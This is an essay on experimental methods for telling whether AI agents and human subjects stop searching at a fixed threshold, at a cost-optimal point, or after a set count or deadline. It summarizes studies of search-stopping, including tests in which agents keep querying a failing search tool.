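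The appeal improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Work written with it won about 77 percent of comparisons overall, 84 percent for essays and 62 percent for translations. The models could evidently do better than they did by default, as one would expect if they normally stop at good enough. But nobody had told them what additional effort would cost or how much better work was worth, so they may also have been guessing how much effort the user wanted. A stopping test should therefore use the same adjectives for every threshold. If the instructions call 70 "adequate" and 90 "excellent", the agent may respond to the words and not to the numbers.

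### Asking people to set a threshold

An experiment shows that just having to name a threshold can change how people search. Bugbee and Gonzalez, in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, had 143 people play 50 rounds with ten boxes each. The boxes' values clustered around 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, but the participants didn't know this. They saw one box at a time, couldn't return to a box they had passed, and earned 6 cents only if they selected the best of the ten.

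One group chose without stating a threshold. Before seeing each box, the other two groups stated the lowest value they would select. The software held one of these groups to its thresholds by disabling the button that would have contradicted them, while the other group could ignore its thresholds.

| Group | People | Boxes opened | Rounds with the best box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 52 | 5.08 | 46% |
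| Binding thresholds | 45 | 3.55 | 38% |
| Non-binding thresholds | 46 | 3.20 | 34% |

An optimal player would have opened 5.92 boxes. People who set binding thresholds stopped too early in 53 percent of rounds, compared with 38 percent for people who set none. Binding thresholds averaged 66 and non-binding ones averaged 59. Neither kind changed significantly from the first box to the last or improved with practice, although the optimal threshold falls as the boxes run out.

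Bugbee and Gonzalez also report that the non-binding group followed its own thresholds for only 21 percent of boxes, and that for 56 percent, people passed a box they had planned to select. These figures are hard to believe. Only about a third of the boxes were worth at least 59, the average threshold, and no more than about half could have reached the thresholds, however widely those varied around that average. The figures would make sense if the analysis had switched the categories, so that people followed their thresholds for 79 percent of boxes. In that case, they also chose correctly more often when they followed their thresholds (40 percent) than when they didn't (18 percent), which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

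The differences between the groups don't depend on those figures, and participants were assigned to groups at random. Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that thresholds are an artificial constraint and that people normally decide from experience. A more modest reading is that people are bad at naming a threshold in advance. Either way, an experimenter who wants to know an agent's threshold should ask in a copy of the run, because asking in the original could shorten the search. We can't tell from this experiment whether people adopt a threshold that someone else announces, since these participants chose their own.

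### When people satisfice, and at what level

Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, tested a theory by Charles Manski in which satisficing is the result of a calculation. The decision maker knows that the payoffs lie between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, but not how likely each value is. They can take an arbitrary option for free, pay *K* to find the best option, or pay a smaller amount *k* to learn whether any option reaches an aspiration level they choose. They can pay *k* again to check a different level.

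Manski assumes that people want to minimize their maximum regret, the most they could lose compared with the best possible outcome. The best aspiration level is then the midpoint between the bounds, because either answer halves the range. After *M* questions, the maximum regret is

*kM* + (U − L)/2^*M*.

Another question is worth asking as long as it narrows the range by at least *k*, so the best number of questions is the largest whole number that doesn't exceed log₂((U − L)/*k*). With payoffs between 0 and 100 and each question costing 10, that is three questions. The first is about 50, the next is about 75 or 25, and the maximum regret is 30 + 12.5 = 42.5. If finding the best option costs less than 42.5, doing that is better. If a question costs at least 50 and finding the best option costs at least 100, the decision maker should take an arbitrary option.

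In this theory, the cost of a question changes how many questions people ask but not their first aspiration level, even though they are optimizing. The theory doesn't directly apply to the laptop shop, where the agent knows the odds and each page reveals an actual score.

Hey and colleagues gave 48 people 100 problems each, with payoffs between 1 and 100 and varying costs. They generated the payoffs by a procedure designed to prevent people from assigning probabilities to them. People who took an option without paying for the best one got the lowest payoff still possible given what they had learned. In one example, the payoffs were 55, 18, 75, 19 and 9, asking about a threshold cost 1, and getting the best option cost 10. Taking an option immediately earned 9, and paying for the best earned 65. Asking about thresholds of 40 and then 70 before taking an option earned 73.

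People's choice among the three strategies matched the theory in 56 percent of problems. They satisficed in 61 percent of the problems where the theory recommended it, and in the rest they mostly took an option without paying. They paid for the best option in only 10 percent of the problems where the theory recommended that. They also asked too few questions. In the 1,056 problems that called for three questions, they asked just one in about half and all three in only 69.

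Their aspiration levels were closer to the theory. When the midpoint between the remaining bounds rose by a point, the level people chose rose by about a point too, though it was typically about 7 points above the midpoint. They based their standard on what they knew to be possible and revised it after each answer, much as Simon expected.

The participants' strategies may have matched the theory poorly because they had a different goal from the one it assumes. They earned an average of 31.8 points per problem, compared with 24.3 for someone following the theory. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants may have been maximizing their expected income, perhaps on the mistaken assumption that all payoffs were equally likely.

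## Ruling out stops set by a count, a clock or a deadline

An agent may have no threshold. It could open a set number of pages and buy the best laptop it found, stop after a set time, or keep going until it has used up its budget. Such an agent can look like a satisficer. If it always opens three pages, it buys the laptop scoring 70 or 85 that the experimenter plants on the third page, whether each inspection deducts 8 points or half a point. From the log, it then appears to have a low, fixed standard.

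Averages don't reveal it either. At a cost of 2 points per page, an agent that always opens five pages has the same average search length as one with a threshold of 80. Its average score is lower, 73.3 instead of 80, but a low score could have many causes. The spread of search lengths is a better clue, because the five-page agent's searches all have the same length, whereas a fifth of searches with a threshold of 80 end at the first page.

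Comparing the best option an agent had found when it stopped with the best it had found when it continued can also mislead. If an agent always opens five pages, its best score so far averages 50 after one page, 67 after two, 75 after three, 80 after four and 83 after five. Its best laptop so far is therefore better on average when it stops than when it continues, as it would be for an agent with a threshold, even though the scores don't affect when it stops.

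The table gives the median number of pages that each of four agents opens in a shop with fifty laptops. Under the instructions, an agent may open only a limited number of pages and may return to earlier ones.

| Agent | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 8, pages twice as slow | Buys the last laptop opened (limit of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 80 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 85% |
| Always opens five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20% |
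| Stops after the time six pages take | 6 | 6 | 3 | 17% |
| Uses the whole limit | 8 | 16 | 8 | 12.5% |

Slow pages are a less reliable test than the table suggests, because a cost-optimal searcher with a hidden time penalty would also open fewer of them. Language models also often have no access to a clock, so they are more likely to judge elapsed time by the number of turns they have taken or the amount of text in their context window.

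### The last option opened

If an agent plans to open N pages and the order is random, the best laptop is equally likely to be on any of them, so the agent chooses the last one it opened only one time in N. An agent with a threshold almost always buys the last one, unless it runs out of pages. In Study 1 of Bhatia and colleagues' box game, people opened an average of 3.90 boxes per round. If they had been stopping at a fixed count, they would have chosen the last box about 25 percent of the time, but they chose it 86 percent of the time.

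The 25 percent benchmark is too low, though, because it is calculated as if everyone opened the same number of boxes every time. A person who opens one box and takes it has always chosen the last one. If people planned to open one box in half the rounds and about seven in the other half, the average would still be 3.9, but they would choose the last box in 57 percent of rounds. The observed 86 percent is still far above that. To avoid the problem, an experimenter can group the runs by length and compare the share of *n*-page runs that chose the last page with 1/*n*, leaving out runs that ended at the first page.

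The evidence from real purchases is less clear. *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2009), an early version of the study of online book buyers, looked at the stores people visited on the day they bought a book. In a tenth of purchases, the buyer had visited more than one store. Of these buyers, 62 percent bought from the last store they visited and 38 percent went back to an earlier one. If they had planned in advance to visit two stores, 50 percent would be expected to buy from the last one, and fewer if they had planned to visit more.

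Most of the returns don't contradict a threshold, because in 58 percent of them the buyer had already visited every store they were known to have used. About 16 percent of these searches still conflict with a fixed threshold, but many of those buyers may have preferred Amazon. Among buyers who had visited several stores, 53 percent of those who bought from Amazon had gone back to it, compared with 25 to 30 percent for the other stores. The laptops in a stopping test differ only in their scores, which rules out this explanation.

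A second test is whether a good find makes the agent stop. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, point out that if people fix the number of shops in advance, the price at the first shop can't be correlated with their decision to go on. If they instead stop once a price is below some threshold, they are more likely to go on after a high first price. The test works even when people plan different numbers of visits, because the first price is random and unrelated to their plans.

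In an experiment by Düll and colleagues, almost 2,600 online workers could search up to 100 shops for the lowest price of a fictitious product, but had to type in a 16-digit code to see each price. Neither a fixed price threshold nor a fixed number of searches fully described their behavior. A fixed threshold doesn't allow people to return to earlier shops, but many did. In several treatments, prices also affected whether people kept searching, which wouldn't happen if they had set the number of searches in advance. A model with a fixed number of searches predicted how much people searched and what they paid about as well as a threshold model did, so we can't determine from such totals which rule people follow.

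People may also combine rules, such as a threshold with a maximum of *n* searches. In the laptop shop, an agent with a threshold of 80 and its own limit of five pages would go back to an earlier laptop in about 26 percent of runs, as in the five-page shop, but with many pages still unopened. It would always go back after exactly five pages, whereas an agent that gradually lowered its standard would go back after different numbers of pages.

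### Stopping by elapsed time

Caplin, Dean and Martin tested a clock rule on the students who searched through sums written in words. Under this rule, a person searches for a fixed time, whatever the options are worth, and then takes the best one found, so a single time should separate continuing from stopping. The researchers grouped rounds by the number of switches to a new option and plotted the average time of each switch. In general, they found no such cutoff. People whose first selection had a high value stopped quickly, and those who switched most took significantly longer, as expected if people stop once they find an option above a threshold value.

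One weakness is that the graphs show when people switched, not when they ended the round. Someone who always searched for a full minute but found a $15 option after ten seconds would probably also stop switching then, because few other options could beat it. An agent's log avoids this ambiguity because it records every page the agent opens.

### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, by Chubin Zhang and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on what makes AI agents stop. Seven agents answered questions that each required two facts from Wikipedia. For each question, the agent had ten paragraphs to search and could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. Zhang and colleagues made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two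 or three useless results, failed only from the third result on, or worked normally. An agent that always gave up at the first useless result would miss facts it could have found once the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would use up its actions on a broken tool.

After each result, the researchers copied the run and asked the copy whether that result was useful or useless. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. When they first retrieved a paragraph with a needed fact, most of these agents called it useful 77 to 98 percent of the time, so they were not just calling everything useless.

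After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 percent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the software made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

Some persistence was reasonable because the basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The agents might also have believed that more searching would help. To check, the researchers asked copies of three smaller models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them, so its beliefs don't explain why it kept searching.

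### Comparing histories of the same length

If agents respond to useless results, they should be more likely to stop as those results accumulate. One test compares how often they answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two. When a tool fails from the start, this test can't separate the effect of failures from the effect of time, because both increase together. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had seen, scored +0.5 on this measure and so appeared to respond to the failures.

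Zhang and colleagues therefore use a *time-matched contrast*, which compares different histories at the same step. Suppose the agent has seen four results, and it judged all four useless in one history but judged the second useful in another. The contrast is the probability of answering after the first kind of history minus the probability after the second. They calculate it at each step from the third result to the sixth and combine the values. They leave out the final action because it is the agent's last chance to answer.

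The contrast is zero for an agent that stops at a set step or at the deadline, since the two histories have the same length. It is positive if an unbroken run of useless results makes the agent stop, and negative if the agent tends to answer once it has found something useful.

| Agent | Basic prompt | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Software enforces stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
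| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

In the last column, the software only lets the agent answer once it has judged five results in a row useless. This rule guarantees a positive contrast, so the column mainly shows how large the contrast is when stopping depends on the run of useless results.

Qwen3-32B's results show why the simpler measure misleads. When the prompt stated the budget, the model was 32 percentage points more likely to answer after four or five failures than after one or two. Zhang and colleagues had predicted no increase. At the same step, however, the model answered equally often after both kinds of history. It had begun stopping earlier, but mostly because of the time that had passed.

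A negative contrast doesn't prove that an agent ignores useless results, because a useful result earlier in the run can be a good reason to answer. A separate analysis estimated the effects of useful and useless results together. Each further useless result lowered the probability that the three smaller models would answer by 1 to 2 percentage points. When the software enforced stopping, each one raised that probability by 15 to 17 points.

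### Doubling the budget

When the prompt stated the budget and showed how many actions remained, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did start to answer, but they waited for the deadline. With a failing tool, they gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers on the last action. When the budget rose from eight actions to sixteen, their median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they made about twice as many searches without getting more questions right.

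With the enforced rule, agents stopped at the same action under both budgets. But with eight actions, stating the budget raised the smaller models' success about as much as the enforced rule did, or more. Scoring only correct answers would not have revealed that these models kept going until the deadline.

An agent that searches longer after a budget increase may not be following a deadline, since the old limit may have cut it off. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents synthesize clinical evidence, 43 of 160 runs in one condition ended without an answer, and three of the four agents often reached the limit of 40 messages. The researchers reran those three agents with a limit of 80 on the tasks where any agent had reached the old limit. In 39 of the 72 new runs, the agent used more than 40 messages. The extra messages raised two agents' scores by about 0.29 on those tasks,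 while the third's rise of 0.07 could have been chance.

Comparing when an agent stops under the two budgets helps to show whether it waits for the deadline or was cut off by it. If it waits, its answers cluster at the last action under both budgets. If it was cut off, its answers under the larger budget should be spread over the steps that the smaller budget didn't allow.

An experimenter has to check for each model whether a limit ended its searches. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) gave the same search procedure to models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model used up its limit of eight search rounds on 78 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the data set, and the larger one did so on at most 0.5 percent. The larger model often stopped too soon. On one data set, a separate checking program found its evidence incomplete on about half the questions. Making the model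 continue on those questions raised its share of correct answers from 16 to 32 percent.

### A price for each search

Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search. After five useless results, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they answered immediately and at most 7 percent if they continued, so stopping was the better choice even without the deduction. Continuing also took about two and a half more searches, which would have lost them another 0.13 points. Even so, they kept answering at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone.

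When Qwen3-32B was shown the price, it seemed to respond partly to the useless results, with a contrast of +0.09. The contrast fell to +0.04, which could be chance, when only runs with the same pattern of tool failures were compared.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed much more. When the tool failed throughout, it now answered 98.5 percent of questions, typically at the seventh action. Its success rate across all the failure patterns rose from 52 to 66 percent. But at any given step, its chance of answering was about the same whether the tool had failed from the start or only from the third result on. A researcher who only checked whether behavior changed with the price might have mistaken this change for cost-optimal search.

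We can't be sure that the price caused the change. The same prompt also stated the budget and allowed the model to answer from memory, and Haiku was never tested with those two instructions but without a price.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning models

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. Most of its run-by-run judgments were not saved, so the researchers compared runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result on. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start. The difference was 21 points for a simulated agent that always stops after judging five results in a row useless.

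Sonnet still often continued too long. In the runs with enforced stopping, it judged five results in a row useless on 65 of 100 questions with a failing tool. Without enforcement, it used up its budget on 29 of those 65. The result comes from only 100 questions and an analysis the researchers had not planned.

Step-by-step reasoning made agents stop earlier but not more sensibly. When its tool was failing, Qwen3-32B answered 97 percent of questions with reasoning switched on, up from 11 percent without it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 percent of questions before seeing a real result.

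The failures in these experiments were artificial, and most were easy to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues used misleading paragraphs on the right topic, the agents judged them less accurately but still rarely stopped after five useless results. In the main tests, the tool never recovered after more than three failures. When it recovered only after five, enforced stopping made both Qwen3 models do worse because it ended the search just before the tool started working again. The researchers used newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, only to label what other agents had written, so the results don't show how those models would stop.

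### Applying the method to the laptop shop

These experiments test what makes an agent leave a failing source, not how it chooses among options of varying quality. An agent with a broken tool never finds an acceptable option, so one that satisfices by searching until it has enough evidence to answer will keep using the tool until its budget runs out. Most of these agents did this, so the results aren't evidence against satisficing.

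A run of bad results from a broken tool suggests that further searching is pointless, but in the laptop shop, where the quality distribution is announced, such a run gives a cost-optimal searcher no reason to stop sooner.

The comparison at a fixed step also works here, but the histories should differ in the best laptop found. The experimenter can restart a run just before the third page opens, when the agent has seen a 34 and a 51, and show a 71 in one copy and an 83 in another. At a search cost of 2 points, an agent with a threshold of 80 continues after the 71 and stops at the 83. An agent that counts pages, watches the time or waits for the deadline does the same thing in both copies, so the comparison shows whether the agent has a threshold at all.

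Doubling the budget also works here. The number of laptops should stay at fifty while the page limit rises from eight to sixteen, and the agent should be able to return to earlier pages, because otherwise the best threshold depends on the limit. An agent with a threshold of 80 then opens an average of 4.2 pages under the lower limit and 4.9 under the higher one, because the higher limit cuts off fewer searches.

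The gap between judgment and action also affects how we interpret an agent's answers about its own search. Suppose a copy of the run correctly estimates that another page would gain 4.2 points and cost 2 points, but the agent buys the 71 anyway. The agent may have a fixed standard of 70, or it may fail to act on that estimate, as Llama-3.1-8B did when its estimates favored answering. Asking the copy a second question can't settle this, but showing the agent a 62 on the third page instead of the 71 can help. If the agent continues after the 62, it has a standard. If it buys the 62 as well, it may just be stopping after three pages.

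## Analyzing the combined experiment

No single change to the laptop shop separates all the stopping rules. Raising the price per page, for example, doesn't affect an agent with a fixed standard, one that counts pages, or one whose standard follows the scores it has seen. An experimenter therefore has to make several changes and look at the whole pattern of results.

The table lists the predictions. Except where noted, each page deducts 2 points and the agent can go back to earlier laptops. The fixed standard is 80. The adapting standard starts at 80 and changes with the scores the agent has seen. In its column, "no change" means no change after the agent has seen the same pages.

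| Change | Fixed standard | Cost-optimal | Adapting standard | Count or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page price raised from 0.5 to 8 | 80 → 80 | 90 → 60 | No change | Same page |
| Top fifth stretched to 160 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 120 | No change | Same page |
| Other scores raised to 40–80 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | Rises | Same page |
| Poor start instead of a good one | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | Falls | Same page |
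| List sorted from worst to best, agent holds an 82 | Takes it | Goes on | Takes it | Same page |
| A 99 revealed, agent holds an 82 | Takes the 82 | Opens the 99 | May open the 99 | Same page |
| Return forbidden, third of five pages | 80 → 80 | 80 → 59.5 | No change | Same page |
| 70 or 90 called "acceptable" | 80, or follows the label | 80 | No change, or follows the label | Same page |
| Page limit raised from 8 to 16 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | No change | Count: same page. Deadline: 8 → 16 |

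Combining every setting with every other, at four prices, would take over 1,500 conditions. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran all 432 combinations of five settings in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a study of agents that operate scientific software, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. Extra time, for example, helped mainly when the agent had enough information to use it. In the laptop shop, we already know from the theory that several predictions depend on the price of a page. Running each change at half a point and at 8 points covers most of these cases in about twenty conditions.

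A model may infer more from a change than the experimenter intended. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a finding by Gui and Toubia that a model told a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume the whole market has shifted. An agent in the shop could take expensive pages as a sign of better laptops, so the instructions should state that the price of a page is unrelated to the scores.

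### From the log to a threshold

The analysis starts from the *stopping hazard*, the probability that the agent stops at a given step if its search has lasted until then. We can model it by extending the formula that Caplin, Dean and Martin fitted to their students' choices:

*h* = Φ((*b* − *tₙ*)/σ),

where *b* is the best score so far, *tₙ* is the threshold on page *n*, σ is the size of the agent's random error, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

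Giving each page its own threshold lets the same model describe several stopping rules. If the agent has a fixed standard, the estimated thresholds are about equal on every page. If its standard falls during the search, the estimates fall too. If it stops after a set number of pages, the score hardly affects its decision and the estimate of σ becomes very large. A search that reaches the end of the list without stopping contributes only decisions to continue.

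To estimate a threshold, we calculate the probability of the recorded decisions under each possible value, which is called the likelihood. For example, in the run that showed 34, 71, 58 and 83, if σ is 5 and the threshold is 80, the agent has a 96 percent chance of continuing each of the two times its best score is 71, and a 73 percent chance of stopping at 83. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 67 percent for the whole run. With a threshold of 70, the probability is 18 percent. The best estimate for a condition is the threshold that gives all its runs together the highest likelihood.

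### Mistakes that look like a hidden cost

The model needs an error term because, as in the cost test, occasional mistakes shorten searches even when the threshold is right. For example, the earlier agent with a threshold of 80 makes the wrong decision one time in ten, so in 100 runs it mistakenly buys about 8 first laptops scoring below 80 and passes over about 2 scoring 80 or more. The 8 bad purchases are final, but the agent will probably still buy the 2 good laptops after seeing the next page.

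Bhatia and colleagues give a more extreme example from their box game, with a threshold of 900 gems and a mistake one time in four. The first box leads to a mistaken stop 22 percent of the time and a correct one 8 percent of the time. The average reward across both kinds of stop is about 622 gems, still far below the threshold. Bhatia and colleagues report 499.66, which is roughly the average for the mistaken stops alone.

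The next table shows what happens to a cost-optimal searcher at three prices if it makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Price per page | True threshold | Pages without mistakes | Pages with mistakes | Threshold inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 5.3 | 81 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 3.7 | 73 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 56 |

We would expect the thresholds in the last column from an error-free agent with a hidden cost of between one and two points per page. Varying the price doesn't reveal that the agent's errors are being mistaken for a hidden cost, because the apparent hidden cost is nearly the same at every price. Fitting the individual decisions with an error term does reveal this, because the log contains purchases too far below the threshold for a hidden cost of that size to explain.

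### How many runs

Under a threshold of 80, searches last 5 pages on average with a standard deviation of 4.5. Under a threshold of 90, they last 10 pages with a standard deviation of 9.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, an experimenter needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4.5² + 9.5²) / (10 − 5)² ≈ 35

runs per condition. The formula is approximate because a few searches are very long, so it is worth checking the number by simulation. It also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. If one decision in ten is wrong, the averages move closer together, to 3.7 and 5.3, and the experiment needs about 90 runs per condition.

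Planting values requires far fewer runs. The experimenter restarts a run from just before the third page and shows the agent a value of 85, which a cost-optimal searcher should accept when a page costs 2 points and refuse when it costs half a point. Even if the agent chooses wrongly one time in ten, seven runs at each page cost give a better than 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

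### Forty runs of one prompt

All these numbers assume independent runs. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Models played a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, so a predictable player can be exploited. Foster wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters that stood for the two options and their order, and collected 40 replies to each version from the open models. When the matching player got an extra prize for one option, Google's Gemma 4 chose that option in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompts, so the last 39 replies to each of those 65 prompts added almost no information.

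In another version of the game, Gemma chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Because the order was balanced, its overall split was exactly even. Thresholds can average out in the same way. An agent that stops at 70 under half the wordings and at 90 under the other half has an average threshold of 80, which looks optimal at 2 points per page.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated replies to one prompt may well be independent samples of the model's responses to it, but they aren't like answers from different people. We can therefore measure very precisely how an agent responds to one prompt from thirty runs, yet learn little about how it responds to others.

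*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the *intraclass correlation* to measure the share of the total variation in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks. Here it measures the share that comes from differences between wordings. With *m* runs per wording and an intraclass correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If ρ is 0.3, 300 runs are equivalent to about 31 independent runs when spread over ten wordings, and about 188 when spread over a hundred.

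Every condition should use the same set of wordings so that the experimenter can compare thresholds within each wording. The experimenter should then calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole wordings, not single runs. Lin recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, and warns that a comparison of fewer than about five models applies only to those models.

Seemingly trivial details of an experiment can greatly affect its results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. The experimenter should repeat the main conditions at several temperatures, since a result at only one may be unrepresentative.

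The experiment also needs to vary the *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages what it sees. One version might keep the text of every opened page in view, and another might replace old pages with a list of scores. Wiedmann and colleagues held the harness constant and still found that in 42 percent of configurations, an agent finished its task in some runs but not in others. To compare configurations reliably, they needed about five runs of each.

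### Fixing the plan in advance

Runs are cheap, and an experimenter who tries enough wordings and measures will eventually find some that favor either rule. Lin therefore recommends registering the prompts, the model version and settings, the planned analysis, and the limits of the intended claims before the main runs. The experimenter can still refine prompts by trial and error first, if they register that stage separately and later report the dropped versions. For a stopping test, the plan should also specify the held-out conditions, the formula for each rival rule, and the grounds for excluding a run.

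*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* is a good model for reporting because it lists every registered test with its outcome, including the failures, and every departure from the plan. Zhang and colleagues had defined their time-matched contrast only after seeing earlier results, so they registered new predictions for it and tested them on 300 fresh questions. All nineteen tests passed. Bin Tareaf's study has a public registration, but Zhang and colleagues kept their plan in their own files, so readers have to trust its dates.

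Zhang and colleagues also ran their measures on simulated agents whose stopping rules they knew. The simulations showed that no measure could detect an agent that stops after seven useless results in a row, because the budget of eight actions ran out first. Before testing a real agent in the laptop shop, the experimenter can simulate an agent for each column of the prediction table and check that the analysis identifies all of them.

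### An invented agent

Suppose an experimenter tests an agent in six conditions, with ten wordings of each. The agent states the odds correctly, and doubling the page limit doesn't change when it stops. The experimenter fits the rival rules to three conditions, with prices of 0.5, 2 and 8 points per page, and holds out the other three. One of the held-out conditions has a price of 4.5 points per page. The other two are the stretched top fifth and the five-page shop without returns, both at 2 points per page.

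In the first three conditions, the observed thresholds are 85, 80 and 71. The agent responds to the price in the right direction but by too little, since the optimal threshold moves from 90 to 60. Four rules compete to explain this:

- A fixed standard fits best at 79.
- Cost-optimal search fits best with a hidden cost of about 0.15 points. A larger one would improve the fit at the low price and worsen it at the high one.
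- An agent might optimize but give the stated price only 40 percent of its weight, with a hidden cost of about 1 point. It would stop at 84, 81 and 71.
- An agent might start from a standard of about 80 and move 46 percent of the way to the optimal threshold. It would stop at 85, 80 and 71.

The last two rules fit these conditions almost equally well, so we use the held-out conditions to decide which is right. In each held-out condition, the agent sees a 34, a 51 and then one of two planted values, with 30 runs for each value. At a price of 4.5, the agent takes a 73 in 8 runs and an 82 in 27. In the stretched shop, it takes a 90 in 2 runs and a 110 in all 30. Without returns, it takes a 65 in 2 runs and a 78 in 27.

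The table gives the thresholds that each rule predicts and the log-likelihood of these 180 decisions under that rule. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Each rule's error size is the estimate from the first half, about 8 points for the first two rules and 5 for the others.

| Rule | Price of 4.5 | Top fifth stretched | No return | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | 79 | 79 | 79 | −136 |
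| Cost-optimal, hidden cost | 70 | 119 | 59 | −160 |
| Price at 40 percent of its weight | 76 | 122 | 60 | −291 |
| Partial adjustment | 76 | 99 | 71 | −53 |
| Observed threshold | 76 | 97 | 72 | |

Tossing a coin for each decision would score −125, so both textbook rules predict worse than chance. An adapting standard does no better than the fixed one here, because every run shows the same two pages first. A rule based on page count alone can't score above −124, because every planted value is on the third page.

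The rule that gives the price too little weight fitted the first half almost perfectly but then made the worst predictions of all the rules. It predicted a 1 percent chance that the agent would take the 110 in the stretched shop, and the agent took it every time. Varying only the price would not have revealed this failure.

To see how much better any rule could have done, we can follow *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model fitted to other environments with one fitted to the held-out environment itself. In the invented experiment, a separate threshold fitted to each held-out condition scores about −52, so partial adjustment captures nearly everything a threshold can explain.

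Bhatia and colleagues fitted every rule to all their data, and they note that their penalty for extra parameters only roughly reflects a rule's flexibility. Holding out whole conditions avoids this problem, because flexibility doesn't help a rule predict a condition it wasn't fitted to. Holding out random runs from the same conditions would be a weaker test, since a rule could pass by fitting a separate threshold to each price.

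### Why an agent might adjust too little

Partial adjustment describes the invented agent's behavior but doesn't explain it. Bin Tareaf found similar behavior in real models with a method much like planted values. In the game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. In the altered version, refusing an offer earns the responder 40 points, so the responder should refuse anything lower. Bin Tareaf showed twelve open models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Only the one model trained to reason put its threshold where it should be. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. The models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the proportions may not hold for larger ones.

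The invented agent may follow different rules under different wordings. If five wordings made it a cost-optimal searcher and five gave it a fixed standard of 80, its average thresholds at the three fitted prices would be 85, 80 and 70, nearly the same as those observed. Its averages in the held-out conditions would also match closely. The experimenter therefore has to look at each wording separately. If the thresholds for the ten wordings all lie between 82 and 88 at the lowest price, the agent really is adjusting partway, and the pattern doesn't come from averaging.

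A hidden cost can't explain the observed thresholds either. It would have to be 0.6 points at the lowest price, zero at the middle one and minus 3.8 at the highest.

The agent may instead be unable to work out a good rule or to carry one out. Foster separated these possibilities by also testing models without an opponent and telling them the probability with which to choose an option. None of them followed it reliably without a random number generator. The equivalent here is to tell the agent to buy the first laptop scoring 90 or more. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check before interpreting how models balanced a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. It tested how well each model could pursue one of these goals alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored more than 0.9, so the paper placed less confidence in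 Gemini's results.

Suppose the invented agent follows the instruction to wait for a 90 in 29 of 30 runs. Its problem is then choosing the threshold. When the experimenter adds the expected gain from another page to the prompt, the agent's thresholds move close to the optimum, to 89 at the lowest price and 62 at the highest. The agent can weigh a gain against a cost, but it doesn't estimate the gain well by itself.

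It would also have little incentive to learn to do so if it were trained on its score. At 8 points per page, its threshold of 71 earns 57.9 points on average, compared with 50 for a fixed standard of 80 and 60 for the best possible rule. Moving less than halfway from 80 to the best threshold therefore recovers almost four fifths of the points that the fixed standard loses.

### Agents that know the textbook

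A model's training data may have included problems like this one. If the model uses a memorized formula for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, its thresholds will change with the price exactly as they should in the standard shop. In the stretched shop, the same formula gives 80 when the right answer is 120. An agent that sets perfect thresholds in the standard shop but stops at 80 in the stretched shop is probably applying the formula without checking whether it fits.

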